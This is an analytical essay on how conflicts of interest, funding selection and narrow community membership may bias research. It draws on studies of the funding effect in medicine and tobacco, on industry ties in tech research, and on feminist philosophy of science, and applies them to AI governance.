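Now suppose the company reports that its safeguard failed. Bias in this model turns failures into passes, so the company has hidden some failures but has no reason to invent any. With u at 0.3, it reports failure for 42 working safeguards and about 466 useless ones, so a safeguard that reportedly failed has an 8% chance of working. An honest company would report 60 and 665, which gives the same 8%. A failure reported by the biased company is therefore just as strong evidence as one reported by an honest company, although a pass is much weaker evidence when the biased company reports it.

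Bad news from an interested source may deserve even more weight than the formula gives it. A company can explain away a borderline failure more easily than a glaring one, so the failures it admits are likely to be glaring. The formula doesn't account for this because u is the same for weak and strong results.

A positive finding is sometimes unwelcome, as when a company finds that its model is dangerous. Ioannidis used "reverse bias" to mean anything that makes a true finding disappear, including conflicts of interest that lead people to bury it. He thought this was probably less common than ordinary bias, but said there was no good large-scale evidence.

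To use any of this, a reader needs to know which result the source wanted, and with AI companies she often doesn't. Suppose a company warns that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, which the reader had thought 30% likely. If the company would rather hide such dangers, the warning goes against its interest and she should move to 87%. If the company gains from sounding alarmed and its u is 0.3, she should move only to 52%. If she had thought the two motives equally likely, she should move to 62%, assuming that a company that would rather hide dangers buries 30% of those it finds. That is below the 70% midpoint because companies that gain from warnings issue more of them, so hearing one makes it more likely that she is dealing with such a company.

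People at the same company may disagree about where its interest lies, so it helps to look at what the company risks by making a particular claim. A company that says its own agents broke into somebody else's computers risks lawsuits and may lose customers. It risks much less by saying that AI in general could end humanity within decades, which may even impress investors. The specific admission is better evidence, though the general warning could still be true.

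### What readers do when they learn of a conflict

Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, tried to measure how much people discount conflicted research. In autumn 2023, they surveyed leading economists, ordinary academic economists and a representative sample of the American public. Each person read nine short vignettes, seven about economics and two about science, in random order.

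Each vignette began with a finding, for example that a ride-sharing company's arrival had benefited a city. The researchers told people that all the articles were of high quality and came from reputable peer-reviewed journals, then asked how much they believed the finding. Next, they revealed a possible source of conflict, such as who owned the data, and asked how this changed their trust. They also randomly varied details such as the amount of a payment or the direction of the result.

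On average, trust fell by 28%. The type of conflict made a large difference:

| Type of conflict | What people learned about the study | Average fall in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | The author had taken money from an interested company or been an expert witness in a similar case | 27% |
| Career | The author of a study that found CEOs underpaid wanted, or later got, a seat on a company board | 36% |
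| Data access | A ride-sharing company owned the data | 20% |
| Data access | The company that supplied the data could review the paper before publication | 52% |
| Ideological | The author of a study about abortion was a party member and a large political donor | 17% |
| Academic | The author had already written a book defending the same conclusion | 12% |

The company's right to review the paper reduced trust the most. When the company had waived that right, trust rose by 12%. AI governance researchers often need a company's permission to study its models, so the terms of that permission may matter more to readers than a grant does.

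The size of a payment made little difference. Trust in a study of a trading strategy fell by 37% if the author had received a $10,000 consulting fee from an interested company, and by 44% if the fee was $1 million. Barrios and colleagues think this suggests bias from motivated reasoning, in which people unknowingly favour a conclusion they want, more than researchers selling their results. The figures measure what readers suspect rather than actual bias. But if readers in Washington react the same way, hearing that a think tank's grant was small won't reassure them much.

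Readers also gave some credit to findings that went against the company's interest. When the company owned the data, trust in the ride-sharing study fell by 27% if the result favoured the industry and by 13% if it was unfavourable. In Ioannidis's model, trust shouldn't fall at all for an unfavourable result. But the readers weren't necessarily irrational, because private data are harder to check for honest mistakes as well as for bias.

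The economists were more forgiving of conflicts in their own specialities. When the author of the trading study had received $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 15% among financial economists but by 36% among specialists in industrial organisation, who study competition between firms. When the author of a study that favoured supermarket mergers had earned $400,000 as an expert witness for a merging company, trust fell by 39% among financial economists but by 23% among specialists in industrial organisation. Neither group trusted findings in its own field less to begin with, as it should have if it had simply expected more conflicts there. Barrios and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the bias of their close colleagues. If so, AI governance researchers and people who work in AI companies are poor judges of how much their own funding matters.

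The 28% understates the effect, because people who expect some papers to be conflicted have already lowered their trust before anyone reveals a conflict. Barrios and colleagues correct for this with a formula:

> discount = r ÷ [1 − λ(1−r)]

Here r is the fall in trust and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted. The researchers set λ at 0.39, the share of papers in the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, that had some potential conflict between 2019 and 2023. With r at 0.28, the discount also happens to be 39%, so a conflicted paper is worth 61% as much as the same paper without the conflict.

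The measure Barrios and colleagues use understates this loss. They value a paper by how confident readers are after reading it, relative to how confident they were before. In the safeguard example with u at 0.3, confidence is 52% instead of 87%, which they would count as a 40% discount. But the honest study raised confidence by 57 percentage points and the biased one by only 22, so a reader loses about 60% of what she would have learned. By their measure, even a study with u at 1, which teaches her nothing, keeps about a third of its value.

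The percentages also depend on how the researchers turned words into numbers. They counted "somewhat" less trust as a 20% fall and "seriously" less as 50%. When they used GPT-4 Omni for the conversion, the figures were 50% and 75%, so the comparison between types of conflict is more dependable than the overall average. They also counted "completely" distrusting the results as a 100% fall, which can't happen in Ioannidis's model unless the reader already thought the claim impossible. Some people who gave that answer may only have meant that they would ignore the study, but others may have been committing the genetic fallacy.

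All these figures measure how much people trust conflicted papers, not how biased the papers are. Barrios and colleagues acknowledge that the survey alone can't show whether the discount is deserved, and they use comparisons of sponsored and unsponsored studies to check. They also found no significant difference in citations between conflicted and unconflicted papers in two economics journals, so economists may be less suspicious in their own work than when asked about conflicts of interest. Chicago Booth Review's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research* (2025) reports that the researchers want conflicted papers to be discounted in literature reviews, academic promotions and legal cases. Anyone who does that first needs to know how biased the papers are.

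### "You only believe that because..."

Ioannidis's formula is about other people's research, but we can have a similar doubt about our own beliefs. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, agrees with Klement that a belief's cause can be a good reason for it. For example, he remembers that a friend's baby is called Owen and concludes that the baby is a boy. The cause is a problem when it has nothing to do with whether the belief is true.

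In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, roughly the idea that some statements are true by definition and others because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) asks whether this should have made Cohen less confident in his own view.

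According to Vavova, White thinks that Cohen should worry because intelligent people at Harvard disagree with him, and that where he studied gives him no further reason to worry. White also rejects the demand that people have independent grounds for trusting their own reasoning, because nobody could meet it for all their beliefs and it would lead to general scepticism.

Vavova agrees that this demand is too strong, but thinks that influences can undermine a belief even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same opinion, learning this should still make them less confident in it. Her rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments for it. Lacking proof of their own reliability doesn't give people enough reason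 to revise a belief.

She gives the example of an experiment in which you read some data and become convinced that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The experimenters then email you to say that they used subliminal images to make everyone in one half of the group find the data convincing. They won't say which half you were in. You can't reason that because pet therapy works, you must have been in the other half. The email raises the chance that someone tampered with your judgement from a mere possibility to 50%, which is the same as setting u at 0.5 in Ioannidis's formula. If you started out 30% confident, and would normally judge such data as accurately as the honest safeguard test, you should now be 42% confident instead of 87%.

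Most people have no email from the experimenters. An AI governance researcher might realise that she would probably worry less about extinction if she had trained among AI ethics scholars instead of effective altruists. To apply Vavova's rule, she has to set aside the arguments about AI and ask whether she has reason to think her community misleads people. A record of failed forecasts would be such a reason, but merely having been introduced to the subject by effective altruists would not.

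But if she considers the two communities equally good at judging evidence, she is in Cohen's position. Vavova thinks he did have reason to doubt himself, because one school was wrong and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. He would have had such a reason if he had known, for example, that Harvard's leading philosopher was so charismatic that students believed whatever he said, while Oxford's was dull. A venture capitalist who thinks fears about AI are overblown should do the same exercise. Neither of them can dismiss the influence of his investments or her friends by appealing to their own view of how dangerous AI is.

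## How funding can skew a literature whose authors are honest

Ioannidis's formula needs a value for bias, and a reader who knows only who paid for a study has to guess it. Medical researchers have spent decades trying to measure this bias, mostly by comparing studies with different sponsors. They have found that studies tend to favour the interests of whoever paid for them, which is known as the funding effect. Fraud and pressure cause some of this, but a funder can produce the effect without either. That matters for AI governance, where people on all sides mostly seem to believe what they write.

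### Where money can act

A funder can shape a literature before anybody collects data, by paying for research on one question and not another. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Coca-Cola, which has funded extensive research on the link between a sedentary life and obesity. The link may well be real, but someone who reads twenty papers about exercise and one about sugar will probably get the wrong idea of why people gain weight. Similarly, three tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, and Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* reports that 70% of its peer-reviewed projects examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke.

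Funding can also skew the choice of method. In many experiments on the harms of social media, people take a short break from a platform and researchers look for an improvement. If depression or extremism builds up over years of use, a few weeks off may not reverse it, so the experiment can miss the harm even if the researchers run it correctly. A company that holds the data can steer the method too. Barrios and colleagues describe leaked messages from Uber about an academic who wanted its data for an unpaid, independent study. Executives worried about losing "editorial control". A senior colleague thought the risk was low, partly because "we also decide what data we share with him".

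Researchers also choose how to analyze their data. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 10% of the time. Studies of whether the platform had affected the 2020 American election used a stricter rule that adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. One of these studies found a 2.6% fall in votes for Trump among people who had left the platform. That result missed the strict threshold but would have passed the lenient one. Either rule is defensible, and the strict one is probably better practice. The skew comes from using the lenient rule for benefits and the strict rule for harms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose these cases to make a point, so we can't infer from them how often this happens.

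Sponsors sometimes decide which results are published. Philip Morris bought a German laboratory in 1970, and Philip Morris executives chose which findings to publish. They withheld evidence that the smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, but published a study that suggested a link between lung cancer and green tea. Technology companies have the same power over their own staff, who usually need approval to publish. Facebook employees have published a paper about an intervention that seemed to reduce hate speech, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by the company about an intervention that failed.

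Finally, authors have to interpret their results. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* examines a review funded by the tobacco industry, whose conclusions about smoke changed while it was being written. Defenders of tobacco funding argue that academics keep the final say over their text. The article replies that the industry funds such work to make sure favourable messages get published.

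### A funder who only picks people

Money also affects who stays in the field, even if the funder never interferes with a study. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled this process in a 2017 paper, *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*. As Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe it, a field starts with honest scientists who differ in their views and methods. An industry funds the ones whose approach tends to suit it and otherwise leaves them alone. The money helps them publish, and their publications help them win promotion and more money. Over time their approach becomes more prestigious and common.

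Suppose there are two methods for testing whether products are harmful. Method A finds harm in 80% of tests and method B in 20%. If researchers use each method half the time, 50% of all tests find harm. Then a company that dislikes findings of harm gives its grants to researchers who already use B. Once the mix has shifted to 10% A and 90% B, only 26% of tests find harm (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20%), even though no researcher has changed methods or faked a result. A funder with the opposite preference could shift the mix to 90% A in the same way, and 74% of tests would then find harm.

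The funder can do this without funding the whole field. Suppose the company's grants let each user of B run twice as many tests as each user of A, and universities hire the next generation of researchers in proportion to how much each side has published. The share of tests that find harm then falls from 50% to 40% in the first generation, 32% in the second and 27% in the third.

The example doesn't specify which method is right. If A produces many false alarms, the company has improved the literature, though for selfish reasons. Either way, the number of studies on each side reflects the funder more than the products.

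This kind of skew is also hard to detect, because a comparison of company-funded and independent tests that both use B will show no difference. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that new studies tend to copy the designs of older ones, so the favoured method can spread to researchers who never took the company's money. The gap between funded and independent work then shrinks while the literature as a whole becomes more skewed.

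### What medicine has measured

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual way to measure a funding effect. Analysts collect the trials of a class of drugs, sort them by declared funding and compare the outcomes. Researchers have published hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues combined 75 of them, covering more than 8,000 trials, in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence.

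Lundh and colleagues found that studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the drug or device worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if half of the non-sponsored studies of a drug reported that it worked, we would expect about 64% of the sponsored ones to do so. They rated the evidence on reported results as moderate in quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low.

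Sloppy work doesn't seem to explain the gap. The sponsored studies were no worse at randomly assigning patients to treatments or at following them up, and they were more often satisfactory at blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is a bias that the standard checklists don't catch. For example, a trial that compares a new drug with too small a dose of an old one might pass every item on the checklist.

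An innocent explanation for the better results could be that companies pay to test the drugs most likely to work. It's harder to see how that could explain another of the review's findings, that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often, though this comparison rests on only six papers.

Barrios and colleagues pooled 53 medical articles on the same subject and found an overall odds ratio of 1.39. The odds of a favourable finding are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one. In their introduction, they describe the result as sponsored studies being 1.4 times "more likely" to favour the sponsor, which makes the effect sound larger than it is. If 50% of unsponsored studies are favourable, an odds ratio of 1.39 means that 58% of sponsored ones are.

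The last column of this table converts each odds ratio into u, the bias term in Ioannidis's formula, on the assumption that bias explains the whole gap.

| Type of study | Odds ratio | Sponsored studies that are favourable, if 50% of unsponsored ones are | Implied u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 1.26 | 56% | 0.12 |
| Meta-analyses of meta-analyses | 1.37 | 58% | 0.16 |
| Cost-effectiveness studies | 2.09 | 68% | 0.35 |
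| Observational studies | 22.4 | 96% | 0.91 |
| All types | 1.39 | 58% | 0.16 |

These differences affect how confident a study should make a reader. Suppose she is 30% confident in a claim and would be 87% confident after an honest study supported it. She should end up just under 70% confident if the study is a sponsored randomised trial, but barely above 30% if it is a sponsored observational study with the same nominal power and error rate.

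Barrios and colleagues suggest that randomised trials do better because researchers have to register them in advance and follow accepted protocols, while other studies depend more on assumptions that an author can adjust. The overall figure is close to the one for trials because their pooling method gives more weight to precise estimates. It would therefore be a mistake to apply 1.39 to AI governance, which runs few trials. Its researchers mostly write arguments, reviews, forecasts and policy analyses, which leave them at least as much freedom as an observational study does. It doesn't follow that u is 0.91 for AI governance, because a drug company usually has a more direct stake in the result than a foundation does.

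Cost-effectiveness studies show how much that freedom can affect conclusions. Every company-sponsored study in *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* concluded that the sponsor's cholesterol drug was good value. Some of these studies compared it with rival companies' drugs, so it's doubtful that all of them were correct. The gap between studies with different funding is smaller in clinical trials, but it persists. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those with both industry and other funding. Both figures may be high partly because doctors cite successful trials more.

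The most extreme measurement comes from tobacco. In 1998 Barnes and Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. An author's ties to the tobacco industry predicted whether a review would find passive smoking harmless, and no other factor they tested did, including the review's quality, peer review, year and the health outcomes it covered. Bero writes that reviews that found no harm were about 90 times more likely to have industry funding, though this is probably an odds ratio too.

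But tobacco is a bad model for honest research. Tobacco companies' lawyers chose many of the projects and helped design some of them, and a congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in one study funded by the Center for Indoor Air Research. The figure of 90 therefore reflects direct control as well as selection. Bero also had sympathetic funders, including the American Cancer Society, but others can check her count against the same 106 reviews.

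### Topics and findings in technology research

The evidence closest to AI is mostly about which subjects researchers study. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for ties between the papers' authors and Meta, X, Google and Microsoft, which all own social media platforms. An author had a tie if they had worked for one of these companies, taken its money or collaborated with its employees within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

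They found ties for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Even among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie they should have disclosed. Scientists may judge their own disclosures generously. When Barrios and colleagues surveyed economists, 78% said their own disclosure had been adequate, and 2% said the same of economists in general.

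The 49% counts an author who once wrote a paper with a Google employee, even if the new paper is about X, so it isn't the share of papers that a company paid for. But public records also miss a lot of funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of the journals' academic editors and found that public data had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had an industry tie, and the best-connected tenth accounted for 79% of the years of company support. But those who had published six or more of these papers almost always had a tie, and a third of the papers with an academic editor had an editor with industry ties. This is roughly what the selection model predicts, but we would also see it if companies just liked to work with scientists who were already famous, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

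Bak-Coleman and colleagues also sorted the papers into five topics. Industry ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, social networks and political behaviour. They were more common in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves, where evidence against a platform's design would be most likely to appear. This shows a difference in topics, but the researchers did not test whether authors with industry ties reached different findings from others studying the same topic.

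*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of topics is skewed in AI research too. It compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers that five AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies concentrated increasingly on alignment and on testing models before release, and left research on ethics and bias to the universities. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes uses and problems such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance.

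The figure for universities was also low, at 6%, so whatever keeps researchers away from these subjects affects academics nearly as much as company staff. One likely reason is that companies share little of their data on how people use their models, which would be a form of industry influence that would not appear in a list of grants. Strauss and colleagues had philanthropic funding themselves, from the Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the McGovern Foundation.

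Company-funded papers also get more attention. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences up to 2022. In the last five years of the data, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of unfunded papers. Industry-funded papers also cited each other somewhat more. If citations help people get jobs and grants, this could produce the kind of feedback in the selection model. But companies may have funded stronger teams, and citation counts don't measure whether the findings favoured the sponsors.

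How much a tilt in topics matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Imagine a donor pays for fifty papers on whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon, and nobody pays for any on whether hiring software discriminates. All fifty may be correct. A senator who wants to know about biological weapons loses nothing, but one who wants to know which problem is worse can't find out by counting papers. Deborah Raji worries about this kind of tilt.

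An uneven choice of topics can skew a literature's overall findings when the topics are competing explanations of the same thing. If most papers on political polarisation study users' behaviour and few study the platform's algorithm, somebody who reviews the literature will find more evidence for blaming users, even if every paper is accurate.

### Does the analogy extend to philanthropy?

A philanthropy like Coefficient Giving has no drug or chatbot to sell. If advanced AI turned out to be harmless, its donors would do best to find out early and spend the money on something else. A company with a dangerous product has no comparable reason to want bad news about it. Philanthropies also have fewer ways to interfere with research. They can choose the questions and the people, but they don't normally hold secret test results or decide what a grantee publishes. An AI company can do all of this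 with its own researchers.

Funding effects can occur even when the funder has no product to sell, since central banks also have an interest in whether their policies work. Barrios and colleagues summarise a 2021 study in which Fabo and colleagues examined research on quantitative easing, where a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy. The estimated peak effect on economic output was 0.28 on a standardised scale in papers with a central-bank author and 0.11 in other papers. All of the central-bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the others did.

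Barrios and colleagues set u at 0.5, the difference between all and half. By Ioannidis's definition it would be 1, because bias would have had to turn every would-be negative result into a positive one. A value of 1 is surely too high, since the banks' economists may have better data or understand the policy better, and the comparison doesn't show who is right about quantitative easing. These economists also study their own employer's policy, so they are more like researchers at an AI company than professors with grants.

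Good intentions can also distort research. In 2010 the obesity researchers Mark Cope and David Allison coined the term "white hat bias" for distorting evidence to serve ends that seem righteous. Bero, a critic of industry, likewise expects public health groups to emphasise harm when they communicate risks. Foundations that want to prevent a catastrophe and AI ethics groups that want to stop discrimination face the same temptation.

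Research without commercial funding can report larger effects than research with it. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of cholesterol drugs and found larger benefits in the ones without industry sponsors. The industry-sponsored studies still drew favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28 for the others), although that gap could be due to chance.

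The strongest reason to expect a funding effect in AI governance is selection. Suppose researchers who reason about what future AI systems could do conclude that the danger is serious 80% of the time, while those who study records of past harm conclude this 20% of the time. A donor who worries about future systems will find the first group's proposals more convincing. If its grants shift the mix to 90% from the first group and 10% from the second, 74% of papers will report serious danger, although nobody has asked any researcher to do so. These figures are invented, but the 2022 document about the Horizon fellowship suggests that such a preference exists.

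This kind of selection should affect some conclusions more than others. People who share a donor's fear of catastrophe will tend to agree that advanced AI is dangerous, but they may disagree about what governments should do, as people close to Coefficient Giving did about licensing. So if the donor chose people for their views about risk, their agreement about the danger is weaker evidence than it looks, and any agreement about a particular law would be more informative.

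The size of the skew also depends on who else funds the field. If one donor dominates, little offsets its effect on the mix. If an industry funder supported an equally large group and pushed its mix to 10/90, the average across both groups would return to 50%. That balance would only reflect the equal budgets and would be no evidence that AI is dangerous in half of the cases people study.

None of the studies described here measures a funding effect in AI governance research funded by philanthropy. Strauss and colleagues compare companies with universities, and Gnewuch and Ruas put nonprofit and public funders in a single category. The funding effect is well established in drug research, but a critic who applies it to a foundation's grantees is arguing by analogy.

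The effect of funding would be harder to measure in AI governance than in medicine. Most reports of clinical trials declare their funding, and trials of similar drugs are often uniform enough to compare, but papers on AI governance rarely address exactly the same question. Still, a researcher could pick a question that many people have addressed, such as whether licensing would reduce the risk from advanced AI. She would need papers with and without industry funding. She could then remove the authors' and funders' names, ask raters from different camps to classify the answers, and compare the answers by funder.

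She could also compare what researchers wrote before and after their first grant. If their conclusions changed after the grant and those of similar researchers without grants didn't, the money probably influenced them. If they already held the same views, the donor may have picked them for those views. Each paper would then deserve as much trust as it would without the grant, but the number of papers that agree would be weaker evidence.

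## Whether a narrow membership makes a field miss things

Comparing funded papers with unfunded ones can't reveal an assumption that both sets of authors share. AI governance may well have such assumptions, since many of its early researchers came from one movement. Feminist philosophers of science have studied how researchers can discover the assumptions their field shares. Sandra Harding and Alison Wylie concentrated on who is in a position to notice these assumptions, and Helen Longino on how a community should respond when somebody does.

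### Standpoint theory

The idea goes back to Marxists who thought workers could understand capitalism better than factory owners. Harding developed a feminist version in the 1980s and 1990s, and Wylie defended it in a 2003 essay, *Why Standpoint Matters*. Both held that knowledge is situated, meaning that people's social position affects what they experience, what they ask and what they think needs explaining. A maid knows things about a rich household that the family doesn't, because she has to anticipate what they want while they barely need to notice her.

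Standpoint theorists thought a maid gains a standpoint through critical work, not just by being a maid. This work could include comparing experiences with other maids and working out how the household depends on them. Some maids never do this, and a sympathetic outsider can learn from those who do. Harding advised researchers of any background to start from the lives of marginalized people when choosing their questions.

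The study of monkeys and apes is a common example. For much of the twentieth century, many biologists assumed that males compete for mates while "coy" females wait for the winner. They relied partly on a 1948 experiment in which Angus Bateman found that extra mates gave male fruit flies many more offspring but made less difference to females. Many women joined the field in the 1960s and 1970s. Jeanne Altmann pointed out in 1974 that observers who write down whatever catches their eye will record too many fights, and recommended watching each animal for a fixed time regardless of what it did. Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, who studied langur monkeys in India, saw females seek out several males, sometimes when already pregnant. She suggested that this protects their infants, because males sometimes kill infants they could not have fathered.

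Hrdy later asked why biologists had believed in coy females for so long, and thought women's empathy with female animals had helped change their minds. In 2012 Patricia Gowaty and colleagues repeated Bateman's experiment and found a flaw. Bateman had identified parents by visible mutations, but offspring that inherited one from each parent often died before he could count them.

These researchers may have noticed the problem because they were women, but the evidence for their conclusions doesn't depend on their sex. Men can use Altmann's method and check Gowaty's counts. It's hard to say how much of the change the newcomers caused, because longer field studies and new theories of evolution arrived in the same years.

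### Two objections

Critics of standpoint theory object that being oppressed doesn't make anyone right, and that oppressed people disagree with each other. Wylie accepted this. She denied that any group automatically knows better, and thought we have to find out case by case which social positions help with which questions. The maid, for example, may know a lot about the household but nothing about its taxes. Uma Narayan, another feminist philosopher, warned that living between two social worlds can leave a person confused instead of perceptive. If the advantage has to be shown each time, the fact that most effective altruists are white men isn't enough to conclude that they are wrong about AI.

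Louise Antony named the other objection the "bias paradox" in 1993. Many feminist philosophers criticise male scientists for bias but also deny that anybody can be neutral, so it isn't clear what the scientists did wrong. Antony replied that biases are bad only when they lead away from the truth, and that we can investigate which ones do. By that test, a habit of watching fights is a bad bias because it gives the wrong counts. Harding's answer was "strong objectivity", in which scientists examine their own background assumptions as critically as their data. Kristina Rolin argued that a critic needs only some assumptions that both sides accept for now and that either may challenge later, not neutral ground.

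To answer these replies, critics of AI governance should be able to name an assumption that researchers in the field share and say what it led them to get wrong or ignore. That is fairly demanding, but it doesn't require the critics to be unbiased themselves.

### What critics say the field has missed

The best-known attempt to show that a narrow membership makes a field miss things came from within research on existential risk. When Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised that research in *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the field. It combined transhumanism (the hope that technology will turn humans into something better), total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise the total amount of well-being) and strong longtermism (the view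 that effects on the far future often matter most).

These values can affect what counts as a disaster. Nick Bostrom defined existential risk to include a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". Cremer and Kemp point out that under this definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They suspect that few people would agree with that classification.

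But they also say that a view isn't false just because it's unrepresentative, so this part of their critique doesn't refute anything. A defender can reply that different moral communities specialise in different problems, and that there is nothing wrong with one of them specialising in extinction risk. This is a good answer as long as the other communities have the money to work on theirs.

The more telling example in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024, the republished version) concerns Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which ranks AI as the biggest existential risk of the next hundred years. Ord acknowledges that slowing or halting AI could help avoid the danger, but Cremer and Kemp object that he recommends research on making advanced AI safe instead of, for instance, a moratorium or surveys of what citizens want. Someone who thinks humanity's potential lies in overcoming its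 biological limits has a reason to dislike delay that other people lack.

The field does seem to have neglected the option of slowing AI down. In December 2022 Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, published an essay urging people worried about AI to consider it, because she thought they had been too quick to dismiss the idea. Three months later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with long ties to the same community, called for a six-month pause. So the field did take up the question, partly because of insiders. It's hard to say how much its membership had to do with the delay, since few people outside it were proposing a moratorium on advanced AI in 2020 either.

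Other critics object to the field's boundaries. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think many safety researchers would agree that their field covers any work meant to reduce harm from AI. But they argue that in practice the field treats bias, privacy and the concentration of power as marginal, and that this matters because a field's boundaries affect who gets heard as an expert in political debates.

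Guo and Deng (2024), in *Rethinking AI Safety*, come closer to a standpoint argument. People who write about AI safety often compare it to car safety. Guo and Deng add the Green Book, a guide for Black motorists in segregated America. A Black family whose car had excellent brakes could still be in danger if no hotel for the next hundred miles would give them a room. An engineer who studied crashes might never notice this danger, even though Black drivers had already organised a response to it. The example suggests that AI governance researchers should ask people exposed to AI systems how they already protect themselves, though it doesn't identify a mistake in any existing AI policy.

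In a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that a purely technical agenda for AI safety is inadequate. They didn't want any group of experts, least of all technologists alone, to decide which risks count and whose values AI should follow. Their objection is partly about who has the authority to decide, but the narrow agenda could also lead to a false conclusion. Researchers who called a model safe because it did exactly what its operator wanted would be wrong if the operator were a police state.

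The harshest critique is a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They trace the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do anything a human mind can, to a cluster of ideologies that they call TESCREAL and connect to eugenics. TESCREAL includes transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and several related movements. Torres, who spent ten years in these circles, said in an interview (Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*) that without these ideologies we almost certainly wouldn't be talking about AGI now. DeepMind's founders, for example, were involved in them before they started the company.

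Gebru and Torres's account of eugenics may be good history, but it has no bearing on whether AGI would be dangerous. Their paper also argues, separately from the history, that engineers can test a system built for one job, such as diagnosing a disease, much more thoroughly than a system that is supposed to do everything. If this is correct, the fear of advanced AI is justified and the plan to build a safe version of it is doubtful. So Gebru and Torres may have found a mistake in the field's recommendations, and readers can assess that without taking a view on the history of eugenics.

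Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge. They describe four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Their description helps with Goldman's problem of counting experts who may not be independent. If a student learns about AI risk from a career adviser, joins a forecasting group from the same forum and then writes a paper that cites its forecasts, the advice, the forecasts and the paper aren't three independent confirmations of the danger. The description doesn't, however, reveal a false conclusion or a question the field has missed.

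Some insiders criticise the donors' staff instead. In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress, complained that the movement had about three researchers for every advocate working on AI governance in the United States. He checked the backgrounds of grantmaking staff at five large funders and counted the equivalent of 19 researchers and 5 people with political advocacy experience. He concluded that the funders probably favour research because they are more familiar with it.

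Open Philanthropy had just decided not to fund his group, so he had a stake in this. He also did the sorting himself, counting recent graduates as researchers and giving only 15% of a point to people with about a year of political experience. American tax law discourages private foundations from paying for lobbying, which may explain some of the gap. He did argue that the funders were wrong before explaining why they went wrong, which is the order C. S. Lewis recommended. If he is right, the field has chosen a poor strategy, but its research findings could still all be true. His main complaint was that nobody was acting on them.

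### Longino's four conditions

A standpoint is of little use if nobody listens to the person who has it. Longino, in her 2002 book *The Fate of Knowledge*, treats objectivity as something that communities have to a greater or lesser degree. Individual scientists can't see all their own assumptions, but colleagues who don't share them often can. A community is more objective the better it meets four conditions:

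- It has recognised venues where people can criticise evidence, methods and assumptions.
- It takes up criticism, so that its beliefs change over time in response.
- It has publicly recognised standards that critics can appeal to.
- It has tempered equality of intellectual authority. People may earn more authority by being good at the subject, but not by having money or power.

Longino's account largely avoids the bias paradox because it doesn't require anyone in such a community to be neutral. A community can meet all of Longino's conditions and still be wrong. She also expects communities to cultivate dissent, since a venue for criticism is of little use if everyone there agrees.

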